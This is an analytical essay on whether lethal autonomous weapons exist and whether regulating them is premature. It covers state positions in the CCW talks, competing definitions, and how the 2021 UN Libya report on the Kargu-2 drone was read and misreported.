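# The argument that lethal autonomous weapons do not yet exist, so regulating them is premature

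## Who has said that these weapons do not exist, and in what words?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that choose and attack targets without a person making the choice. This description is loose because governments have never agreed on an exact one. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own international rules. Some governments have said that the weapons do not exist, and that rules would therefore be premature. The first part is a factual claim and the second is an inference from it. Several governments have held one without the other, so their exact wording matters.

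### The forum in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons thought to cause needless suffering or to hit civilians indiscriminately. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty, to which states attach a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to ban or restrict. At the end of 2017 the CCW had five protocols and 125 member states.

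On 15 November 2013 the CCW's members agreed to hold a first meeting on LAWS. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban, welcomed the decision as a first step towards a treaty. Informal meetings of experts followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. In December 2016 the members moved the subject to a more formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first discussed it in November 2017. The group's latest mandate ran to the CCW's Review Conference of November 2026.

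The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement that most of the others want, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), its survey of the positions of 97 countries. A delegation that calls new rules premature can therefore block them without persuading anyone, as long as it keeps objecting. Governments have got round this before by taking an issue out of the CCW. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of that year's meeting, Wareham (2016) recalls that Canada did this with landmines and Norway with cluster munitions, and that both efforts produced treaties, in 1997 and 2008.

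### Common ground, 2013 to 2016

In November 2013, the month the CCW took up the subject, Israel said that LAWS "do not exist currently". Human Rights Watch quotes only those words and does not say whether Israel drew any conclusion about rules from them. Israel also asked other states to keep an open mind, arguing that future LAWS might comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

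Campaigners agreed that the weapons did not yet exist. A Human Rights Watch release that the New Zealand news site Scoop carried that month described fully autonomous weapons as weapons that "do not yet exist", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that nobody had yet developed them. In 2015 Human Rights Watch's memorandum to CCW delegates, *Precedent for Preemption*, repeated that the weapons "do not exist yet", though it said that precursors and military planning papers suggested they were years away, not decades. The memorandum's case depended on the weapons still being in the future, because it argued for a preemptive ban, meaning one that states adopt before anybody fields the weapon. It took as its model the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

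By the April 2016 meeting, the claim that LAWS did not yet exist was close to the common view. Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, recorded "general agreement" on it and named sixteen states that had affirmed it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, Israel, Turkey, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Egypt, Mexico and Ecuador. Three of them, Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico, wanted a ban. The list is the campaign's summary, compiled from published statements and notes taken at the meeting, and it gives no exact words for most of the sixteen, so it is better evidence of the general view there than of any one government's position.

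The statements whose wording is recorded support opposite conclusions. Turkey said that "such weapon systems do not exist", that delegates were working on something "still hypothetical", and that it hesitated over a general prohibition in advance. This contains both the claim that the weapons do not exist and the inference that a ban would be premature. The "therefore" linking the two is Human Rights Watch's wording, not a quotation from Turkey, but Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that reported on the same meeting, also understood Turkey to be hesitant about a ban because the weapons were hypothetical.

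Mexico, by contrast, favoured negotiating a binding treaty and called the proposal preventive "since the weapons still do not exist". Costa Rica wanted states to prohibit the weapons before anyone built them. Egypt asked the sceptics what the difficulty was in banning LAWS now if everyone agreed that there were none. It also saw a contradiction in governments that denied having such weapons but maintained national policies to regulate them. The United States had told the same meeting that its 2012 Defense Department directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" developing them.

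So in 2016 the quarrel was about the inference. Hardly anybody in Geneva was disputing the fact.

### Russia's papers of 2017 and 2018

Russia set out its version of this claim in a paper for the GGE's first session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the paper as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.8. The paper became well known through a shortened quotation that changed its meaning.

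The quotation appeared in *Russia to the United Nations*, a report on the session by the American defence news site Defense One. It begins with Russia's complaint that "the lack of working samples" of such weapons is the main problem in the discussion. After an ellipsis, it says that "this can hardly be considered as an argument" for preventive prohibitions or restrictions. In the shortened quotation, "this" means the lack of working samples, so Russia seems to argue that there should be no rules because the weapons do not exist.

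*Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, Thubron's article for the technology site TechSpot, gives a fuller text. It includes the sentence that Defense One left out, in which Russia grants that "there are precedents" for international agreements that ban a weapon in advance. "This" refers to those precedents. Russia argued that they do not apply to LAWS, which it considered a much wider and more complex class of weapons that humankind so far understands only in a "rather approximate" way.

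In the full passage, Russia concedes that states can ban a weapon before it exists, as campaigners had been saying all along, but objects that nobody yet knows well enough what they would be banning. The lack of samples presumably explains some of that ignorance, but it supports the objection less directly than the shortened quotation suggests. Apart from the question of whether the weapons exist, Russia also worried that restricting them might hold back peaceful uses, because civilian and military autonomy rest on the same technologies.

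Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarized the Russian position more bluntly for Defense One as "we shouldn't talk about these weapons because they don't exist". The wording is Scharre's, and Russia was in fact discussing the weapons at some length. According to *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a summary of one day of the session, Russia wanted the talks to continue in "little steps". Scharre's main complaint was that Russia was being inconsistent, because Russian arms companies were already claiming to develop the weapons that their government said did not exist.

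Russia made its clearest statement in its own name that these weapons do not exist in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a working paper for the GGE's April session. Russia complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" and blamed them on "the lack of both actually operating LAWS and general understanding" of what the term covers. In the same paragraph, it admitted that some states count semi-autonomous and automated systems as LAWS and so believe the weapons are already in wide use.

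Russia concluded from this that, for the time being, delegations could discuss only a general understanding of what future LAWS might be. The word "premature" does not appear in the paper, but a delegation that had come to Geneva hoping to negotiate a treaty would probably have taken this limit to mean much the same thing.

In August 2018, shortly before the next session, the Russian daily Kommersant quoted an unnamed Foreign Ministry official. In the English version, The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018), the official says the technology "doesn't have operational models yet". The article then gives Russia's view that existing law covers autonomous weapons and needs no updating for weapons "that do not exist yet". This links the factual claim to the conclusion more directly than any of Russia's formal papers does. But the remark is anonymous, and one newspaper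 printed it and another translated it, so it deserves less weight than a paper Russia submitted to the GGE.

There is therefore rather little documentary evidence for the complete argument. Turkey in 2016 and the Russian official in 2018 argued that there should be no new rules because the weapons did not exist, but in both cases the link between the two claims comes from someone else's report. In its April 2018 paper, Russia draws a conclusion from the weapons' non-existence in its own words, but the conclusion is the narrower one about what to discuss. The 2017 paper, in the passages that Thubron quotes, argues against a ban on the grounds that the weapons are poorly understood.

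### "Premature" for other reasons

Unlike Turkey and Russia, many governments have called new rules premature without arguing that the weapons do not exist. At the 2016 meeting, France thought it premature to discuss a preventive ban because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, already supplied a standard for judging such weapons. Switzerland also used the word "premature", and wanted a working definition first. The United Kingdom thought it "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Wareham lists all three among the states that affirmed that the weapons do not yet exist, but they gave these other reasons for calling new rules premature.

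States made similar arguments at the November 2017 session. Acheson reports that the United States and the United Kingdom thought it too early for a prohibition, and that France and Germany also called one premature and wanted a political declaration instead. Israel came closest to Turkey's reasoning, arguing that the "futuristic nature" of the weapons and the range of opinions about them called for a careful and gradual approach. Israel also thought it too early to define the weapons, while the United Kingdom thought it too early to ban them before they were defined. Acheson called this a catch-22. Because decisions required consensus, Israel could block a definition, and the United Kingdom could then block a ban for lack of one.

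Three other governments come up often in this connection.

Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, said in March 2018 that it was "premature" to consider a ban. Human Rights Watch quotes the word but does not report a reason. Australia had told the 2016 meeting that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient, and it has also argued that autonomous technology can help avoid civilian casualties. It is not among the sixteen states on Wareham's list, though Wareham does not claim that the list is complete.

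In April 2018, South Korea called negotiating a binding treaty "premature". The reason it gave was procedural. It wanted more meetings to build a common understanding "without prejudging specific policy outcomes". South Korea says that it has no lethal autonomous weapons and does not intend to acquire any, but that statement does not cover other countries' arsenals.

By Wareham's account, South Korea and the United States both affirmed in 2016 that LAWS did not exist. The arguments each made later did not depend on that claim. At the GGE in August 2019, the United States and Russia called treaty negotiations premature. The United States argued that existing IHL was adequate and warned other delegations against stigmatising weapons that "can have military and humanitarian benefits".

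### Russia's case since 2019

Russia's written reasons shifted in the same way. In March 2019 it submitted *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a working paper mostly about how the weapons would be useful. Russia presumed that "potential LAWS" could outperform a human operator and make fewer mistakes, because a machine is not affected by nerves or by moral or religious convictions. It listed possible uses, including destroying military facilities, guarding dams and nuclear power plants, and eliminating terrorist groups. It added that existing law did not need modernising. The word "potential" still faintly implies that the weapons do not exist, but the argument no longer depends on that claim.

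The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (September 2021) opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium, and called it "premature to hold discussions to negotiate rules of conduct". Russia had first made the legal argument that IHL applies to every weapon, including LAWS, and that humanitarian principle or public conscience alone cannot justify a ban. It then added the military argument that autonomy reduces operator error and therefore the risk to civilians. In 2018 Russia had blamed the state of the talks on a lack of both operating weapons and common understanding, but the 2021 paper mentions only the lack of understanding.

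The word "premature" suits the claim that the weapons do not yet exist better than the newer argument that existing law is sufficient. If existing law is sufficient, new rules will be as unnecessary in ten years as they are now.

None of these reasons was new in 2021. Russia had praised the accuracy of highly automated systems in its April 2018 paper, and in August 2018 the anonymous official had said the law needed no updating. But Russia had stopped claiming in its papers that such weapons did not exist, and relied there on the other reasons alone. Its delegates still made the claim in meetings, arguing in March 2019 and August 2021 that there was no proof that such weapons existed. Russia has not explained the difference between its papers and its statements. The change in the papers was visible by March 2019, so the 2021 UN report describing the use of Kargu-2 attack drones in Libya cannot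 have caused it.

The Russian Federation held to this position in its 2024 papers. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, it again called talks on "rules of behaviour" premature and saw no convincing reason for immediate restrictions or bans. It now also said it was "common knowledge" that LAWS can be more effective than a human operator. Seven years earlier, it had told the GGE that humankind understood these weapons only approximately, and it is hard to see how their performance had since become common knowledge if none had ever operated. In a separate paper to the CCW's members, the Russian Federation (2024) repeated that existing law applies in full and needs no adapting, and insisted that any further talks be based on consensus.

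Russia has not withdrawn the claim that these weapons do not exist, and it can still repeat it, because its definition covers only systems that work without any involvement of an operator. But it does not base its case on that claim in its 2024 papers. In *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article for the law-of-war blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako reduces the Russian position to two propositions: humans must remain accountable for lethal force, and each state decides for itself how to ensure that. He also reports that in October 2025 Russia told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that moving the subject out of the CCW would be "counterproductive". He does not list non-existence among Russia's arguments.

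Mako's account covers only Russia, so other delegations may still have made the claim in 2025 or 2026. By 2024, Israel had turned to arguing for the weapons' benefits. In its submission to the Secretary-General, it argued that weapons using these new technologies could meet humanitarian aims as well as military needs, and that armies can use them to uphold international humanitarian law.

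## Does the answer depend on the definition?

Whether lethal autonomous weapons exist depends on how they are defined. The US Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that international forums still have no agreed definition. Russia, the Red Cross and the United States each have their own. Some weapons that armies have owned for decades count as autonomous under one of these definitions but not another.

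### Three definitions

Russia's current definition, from its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". It therefore excludes ordnance and any weapon that involves an operator. It does not mention choosing or attacking targets, which the other two definitions focus on.

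In a statement to the GGE in August 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomous weapons as those that, once someone has activated them, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Rešlová reprints the statement in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook. In the Red Cross's account, something in the surroundings sets the weapon off by matching its "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The person who launched the weapon does not choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the attack. This functional definition classes a weapon by what it does after activation, so even a weapon with very simple machinery can qualify.

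The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after somebody has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the Pentagon kept this wording from the directive's first version, of 2012. The full text, printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, if they can select and engage targets without further input.

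This is also a functional definition, very close to the Red Cross's. The main difference is that the Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unexploded ordnance. It expressly includes "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection".

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement by early December. The January 2023 version therefore seems still to be in force, though it may soon change.

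### The Harpy

Loitering munitions cause most of the difficulty with these definitions. They are expendable weapons that fly over an area, wait for a target and destroy themselves in striking it. The classic example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences.

James Vincent explained how the Harpy works in a 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints. It looks like a cross between a missile and a fixed-wing drone. Its crew launches it from the ground into the target area, where it can stay in the air for up to nine hours. It searches for emissions from air-defence radars and dives onto the source when it detects them. The long flight time matters because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid revealing their position. A missile that arrived while the radar was off would have no signal to home in on, but the Harpy can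 wait for the crew to switch it on again.

The people who launch a Harpy choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of the strike. That fits the Red Cross's definition well, with the radar signal as the target profile.

The American definition is slightly harder to apply, because the directive has a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Someone could argue that the enemy radars in a given area are such a group. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* infers from the Pentagon's examples of a group (a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla) that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" might not be specific enough. "Any radar that is transmitting" seems just as broad,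 and the article concludes that the Harpy was "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. The manufacturer's website calls the Harpy an autonomous weapon.

The table below applies the three definitions to the Harpy and three other weapons. One is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The table assumes that it is choosing its own targets, but this is not a claim that it did so in Libya.

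| Weapon | Russia (2024) | Red Cross (2021) | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | No: it is a munition | Yes | Arguably yes |
| Kargu-2 in autonomous mode | No: it is a munition | Yes | Yes |
| Land mine | No: it is a munition | Yes, on a literal reading | No: the directive does not apply to mines |
| Remotely piloted drone | No: an operator flies it | No: a person chooses the target | No: a person chooses the target |

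The Russian column has no "yes" entries. The Russian definition excludes the first three weapons because they are munitions, regardless of how autonomous they are.

Land mines are an awkward case for the Red Cross's definition. Once a mine is laid, a footstep or a vehicle sets it off, so nobody has picked the victim or the time. Vincent noticed the same problem with a looser definition, "machines that target combatants without human oversight", which would make a land mine a killer robot. One could answer that a mine does not really "select" anything. The Pentagon avoids the question by leaving mines out of the directive.

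The American definition also depends on what a weapon *can* do. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, with some exceptions for defensive and non-lethal systems. A Kargu-2 with a working autonomous mode would therefore count as autonomous even while someone was flying it by hand. This has a practical advantage because, as the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

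### What Russia means by "ordnance"

The word "ordnance" in Russia's 2024 definition almost certainly means munitions. In English it can also mean artillery, or military weapons and supplies in general, but that last sense would make the definition exclude nearly every weapon. In March 2019 Russia submitted a paper in English and Russian with almost the same definition. Where the English has "other than ordnance", the Russian has *не являющиеся боеприпасами*, "that are not munitions". The English text of an earlier Russian paper, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018), also has "not a munition". The usual Russian term for a loitering munition, *барражирующий боеприпас*, contains the same noun.

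On this reading, the clause removes loitering munitions from the discussion, however autonomous they are. Suppose a drone searched a town for enemy soldiers without an operator, shot at them and flew home. It could be a LAWS under Russia's definition, but a drone with the same software that killed the soldiers by crashing into them could not. Russia did not explain in 2018, 2019 or 2024 why this difference should matter.

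None of the three papers mentions loitering munitions by name, so Russia could still classify them as unmanned aircraft. In 2018 and 2019 that classification would have made no difference, because Russia wanted to keep unmanned aircraft out of the talks too. It did not repeat that exclusion in its 2024 submission.

Russia's other test, the absence of an operator, is newer than the munition clause. In 2018 Russia quoted a working definition from its Ministry of Defence, under which an "autonomous weapons system" could work by remote control, autonomously or by a mixture of the two. An ordinary remotely piloted drone met that definition, so such systems already existed. But Russia reserved the term LAWS for future systems with more advanced artificial intelligence. A year later it proposed a definition for the GGE that still excluded munitions and required that the operator have no involvement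 at all.

### Can a weapon under human control have no operator involvement?

The stricter test is hard to reconcile with Russia's position on human control. In its 2024 submission, Russia called human control over LAWS an important constraint. It wanted the weapons' control systems to let a human operator or a higher-level control system intervene and deactivate the weapons. Its list of measures that could reduce risk included continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency. Russia had told the GGE in 2021 that humans must keep control over LAWS however advanced the weapons become.

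If Russia means "without any involvement" strictly, a LAWS would stop being one if an operator watched it continuously, ready to stop it, because that operator would be involved. Russia had gone further in 2018, writing that even an advanced autonomous system "cannot perform its functions without a human behind it". Combined with the strict reading, this would mean that LAWS cannot exist.

Russia probably does not mean that. Its definition covers systems *intended* to carry out missions without an operator, which could just mean that the weapon does not need one, though somebody can still stop it. Russia also counts measures such as limits on the types of target, or on the length and area of the mission, as control, and these do not require anybody to be present during the attack. On this reading, its two positions are compatible.

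But the looser reading makes it harder to claim that LAWS do not exist. It brings Russia's definition close to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which need no further input, though a person can override them. Automatic guns that defend a base against incoming rockets can work this way. Because guns are not munitions, Russia would need another reason to exclude them, and it had given one in 2018.

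### Paragraphs 9 to 11

In paragraph 9 of the 2018 paper, Russia assumed that existing military systems with a high degree of automation or autonomy "should not be classified as LAWS". It thought these systems were accurate enough to comply with IHL and often better than people in fast-moving combat, so it wanted states to keep them. In paragraph 10, it argued on these grounds for keeping unmanned aircraft out of the talks.

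In paragraph 11, Russia questioned whether it was appropriate to define LAWS only by the functions of identifying a target and giving the command to hit it. It wrote that such a definition would have to include "the already available highly automated war systems". Russia also thought that machines perform these functions better than humans under certain conditions, and that a functional definition would send the message that humans wanted to take the functions back from machines.

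Russia accepted that a functional definition would cover weapons already in service, so by its own account the claim that lethal autonomous weapons do not yet exist was false under that definition in 2018. The Red Cross also described autonomous weapons as already in use in its 2021 statement to the GGE. It said that armies mostly use them against certain types of military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close human supervision. This is a general description and not a count of systems.

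Russia can therefore be accused of making the factual claim true by definition, by choosing a meaning of "LAWS" that no existing weapon can satisfy. If being in service is a reason not to call a weapon a LAWS, then we can't learn anything about which weapons armies have from the claim that no LAWS exist. A new weapon couldn't refute the claim either, because it would be classed as an existing highly automated system as soon as an army fielded it.

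Elena Panina, director of the Russian think tank RUSSTRAT, wrote in *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots* (December 2021) that LAWS did not yet exist. She called two reported cases, the Turkish drone in Libya and a swarm of Israeli drones, only "quasi-autonomous weapons", but did not explain what they would have needed to be fully autonomous. *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, a 2020 article in the Indian magazine Seminar, reports that British officials also considered no existing weapon autonomous by their own parameters.

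The charge fits paragraph 9 better than the 2024 definition. That definition does not mention whether a weapon already exists, and a weapon like the drone with the gun could satisfy it. Under the 2024 wording, evidence could disprove the claim that "no LAWS exist", but the claim is much narrower than it sounds because the definition excludes every munition.

### The case for a narrower definition

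Russia has a serious reply to this charge, which is that the drafters of any treaty choose what its terms cover so that the rules apply to the right things. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, calls states' disagreement over a definition unsurprising, because a formal definition would affect which systems they could have.

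A functional definition is broad. It arguably includes land mines, which already have their own treaties, and it includes air defences that few people had thought of as killer robots. When many missiles approach a ship at once, its crew may not have time to approve each shot, so they supervise the system while it fires on its own. The Department of Defense calls such systems autonomous, but it exempts them from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects rather than people. A treaty banning everything that fits the functional definition would ban these defences too, and states with modern navies would be very unlikely to sign it.

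Even the Harpy is not quite what most people fear. Kallenborn told Vincent that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in their backpack. Software that tries to recognise soldiers, however, might mistake the child for one. If a treaty is meant to deal with this newer danger, it makes some sense to reserve a term for it. The GGE's full title also refers to "emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, which gives Russia some grounds for concentrating on future weapons.

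All this is a good argument against treating every autonomous weapon alike, but one can accept it and still call the existing ones autonomous. The Red Cross uses a functional definition but would prohibit only weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposes human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. It considers these proposals consistent with current military practice. The Pentagon likewise starts from a broad definition, then leaves out mines and makes approval easier for defensive systems.

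Russia's munition clause excludes both the Harpy, which homes in on radars, and loitering munitions that use machine vision to target people, so it does not separate the old weapons from the newer danger. The Pentagon's directive makes the necessary exceptions without excluding the newer weapons. Its list of specific exclusions, which includes mines, is almost the same as the one in Russia's 2018 paper. But the directive still covers guided munitions that can select their own targets, which Russia's paper excludes with the words "not a munition".

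## What do Libya and later wars show?

Unlike the Harpy, which attacks radars, the Kargu-2, the small Turkish quadcopter, can attack people. A 2021 UN document seemed to describe it choosing its own targets on a battlefield in Libya. Campaigners took this as proof that lethal autonomous weapons existed, but the document supports much less than they and much of the press claimed.

### What the UN experts wrote

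The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, discussed autonomous weapons in a few sentences of its 548-page final report, in paragraphs 63 and 64. Those paragraphs describe an offensive that the UN-recognised government in Tripoli launched on 27 March 2020, with Turkish help, against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar.

In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It said the attackers were either "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" (larger drones such as the Bayraktar TB2) "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find'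 capability".

The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked which troops. But in paragraph 64 the retreating units face "continual harassment" from the drones and the autonomous systems, so the Panel evidently believed that both took part. Neither paragraph establishes who or what chose the Kargu-2's targets. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one, with somebody watching the video and ordering the attack.

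The best evidence in the passage that the drones acted alone is the word "find". A fire-and-forget missile also needs no link after launch, but a person has already picked its target, whereas a weapon that has to find something presumably starts without a target. The Panel probably used "remotely" to mean just "from a distance", since it also wrote of "remote air attacks" in general, so the word is weak evidence that people were controlling the drones.

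The Panel did not write that a weapon acting alone had killed anyone. Some readers thought it had come close, because paragraph 64 mentions "significant casualties". James Vincent, in an article for The Verge that Rešlová reprints, wrote that Haftar's forces suffered these casualties. In the Panel's report, the phrase refers to losses of the Pantsir S-1, a mobile air-defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. The previous sentence is about defeating the Pantsirs, and this one continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which makes sense for an air-defence system but not for infantry. Trimble read it correctly in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, a report for Aviation Week. Pantsirs have crews, so people may well have died in these attacks, but the Panel attributed the casualties to the drones and the autonomous systems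 together.

The claim about the Kargu-2 is thinly sourced. Trimble reported that a footnote attributed it to a single confidential source. The Panel did include a footnote that reads "Confidential source", but attached it to the last sentence of paragraph 63, which is about electronic jamming. The footnote may cover the whole paragraph. If it doesn't, the sentence on autonomy has no stated source. The Panel also referred readers to an annex, which is an infographic on the weapon.

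*Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published on the French military website Theatrum Belli, raises a related objection. War and the pandemic had kept the Panel from doing much work on the ground, so it relied mainly on testimony and social media. The article asks how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could assert that they were flying entirely by themselves.

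The Panel did not date the Kargu-2 attacks either. March 2020, the date in most press coverage, is when the offensive began. In its list of embargo violations, the Panel called the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition" and gave 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the weapon. It defined neither that term nor "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and it seems to have used them almost interchangeably.

The same list includes a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020 among the weapons transferred to the Tripoli government's side. A Harpy always searches for radars on its own once launched, so it would have been a simpler example of an autonomous weapon than a Kargu-2, which a person can also fly. But the list records transfers, not launches, and the later coverage was about the Kargu-2.

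None of this is necessarily carelessness. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* points out that the Panel mentioned the drone to chastise Turkey for sending weapons to Libya at all. For that purpose, it did not matter whether a person or the drone had chosen the targets.

### How the passage became news

According to Trimble, the passage went unnoticed from March until late May 2021, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Zachary Kallenborn's "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly" (title as recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 121*). New Scientist reported the story at about the same time.

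Other outlets were less cautious than Kallenborn was in his title. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers. It then added "if confirmed", and said the UN experts implied that soldiers had probably died. Military Africa (2021) reported that the drone had "targeted, hunted down and killed" one of Haftar's soldiers as he tried to retreat, but the UN experts' two paragraphs mention no such soldier.

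A Business Insider headline that WikiLeaks shared on 1 June described a "rogue killer drone" hunting a person "without being instructed to". This reverses the Panel's meaning, because the Panel had written that somebody programmed the weapons to attack. Any attack in Libya would therefore have followed human instructions.

Other newsrooms reported the uncertainty. NPR's story, on the website of the public broadcaster WRVO (2021), said the weapon had "made its wartime debut" but cautioned that the UN experts did not explicitly say it had killed anyone. In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), Kallenborn said the drone was clearly used in the conflict, but it was unclear whether it had been allowed to select its target or had harmed anyone while acting autonomously. He said the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state, that it did".

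Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, was more sceptical, telling Vincent that the Kargu-2 could have been used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon.

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the incident in Libya was new. She told The New York Times that loitering munitions had appeared in several earlier conflicts and that several manufacturers already claimed the weapons could act autonomously. If she is right, armies had used autonomous weapons before Libya, so her objection does not support the claim that such weapons do not exist.

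The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu thought the search for a first victim was misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he agreed that the Panel had not established that anyone was killed, but thought it mattered more whether the drone could comply with the laws of war. Those laws protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Whether or not the drone killed any of the retreating troops under attack in Libya, image recognition may not detect that a man lying still is unconscious.

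### What campaigners made of it

Until at least 2016, campaigners agreed that the weapons did not yet exist and asked for a ban in advance. After the Libya story, many of them argued that the weapons now existed.

Stop Killer Robots' statement *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said that the UN document "has revealed that autonomous weapons systems have been used in Libya". It then quoted paragraph 63 without the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", so that the Kargu-2 and similar weapons appeared to be the only attackers. The omitted words left open the possibility that ordinary drones had made the attacks. Defense One had shortened Russia's 2017 paper in a similar way, to the disadvantage of the other side.

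Mary Wareham, one of the campaign's founders, was more careful when she wrote to The New York Times. She said that loitering munitions show human control over life-and-death decisions "eroding, potentially to an unacceptable point", but did not say that a killer robot had attacked anyone. Her worry would be reasonable even if an operator had approved every strike in Libya.

On 16 June 2021 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three co-authors published an article in IEEE Spectrum titled "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned". They wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, and NDTV reported that they hoped it was not too late to put the "genie back in the bottle". Seven weeks later the Financial Times published an article by Russell headlined "It's time to ban autonomous killer robots before they become a threat". *Stuart Russell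 Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists both articles. Their titles are compatible, since a weapon can exist in small numbers before it threatens many people, but they show how easily the campaign could move between banning a present weapon and preventing a future one.

The Future of Life Institute's later material omits this doubt. Its *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* says that the UN experts "documented the use" of a lethal autonomous weapon, and a timeline dates this first use to March 2021, the date of the experts' report. The institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* lists the Kargu-2 first among its four examples.

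Some journalists used the story against Russia. A July 2021 Washington Post article, which The Nation Thailand also carried, contrasted Moscow's position that the weapons "don't exist yet" with "the facts on the ground" in Syria and Libya, where weapons that make their own decisions were supposedly "already killing people". The UN document does not support the claim that they were killing people in Libya.

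### The Turkish denials

In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), unnamed military sources on the Turkish side confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya on multiple occasions. They said the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, gave much the same account in remarks to Nikkei Asia that The EurAsian Times quoted. He said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone carries it out. He also said that the autonomous technology was for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles", and that for anything more "we are not there yet". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* presented this as a denial the company had been forced to make.

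İsmail Demir, then Turkey's defence procurement chief, denied the reported use but said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". He insisted that Turkey never attacks a target it has not identified with complete certainty. His claim about the technology is hard to reconcile with Güleryüz's "not there yet", unless the two men meant different capabilities.

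Demir also based his assurance on the command procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces. But the Panel described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, and Demir did not say who operated the drones. If Libyans did, Turkish procedures would be weaker evidence of what happened.

These denials deserve some weight because the people who made them were in a position to know. But they were also defending an export product and a government that the Panel had just accused of breaking an arms embargo.

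### Why outsiders can hardly settle it

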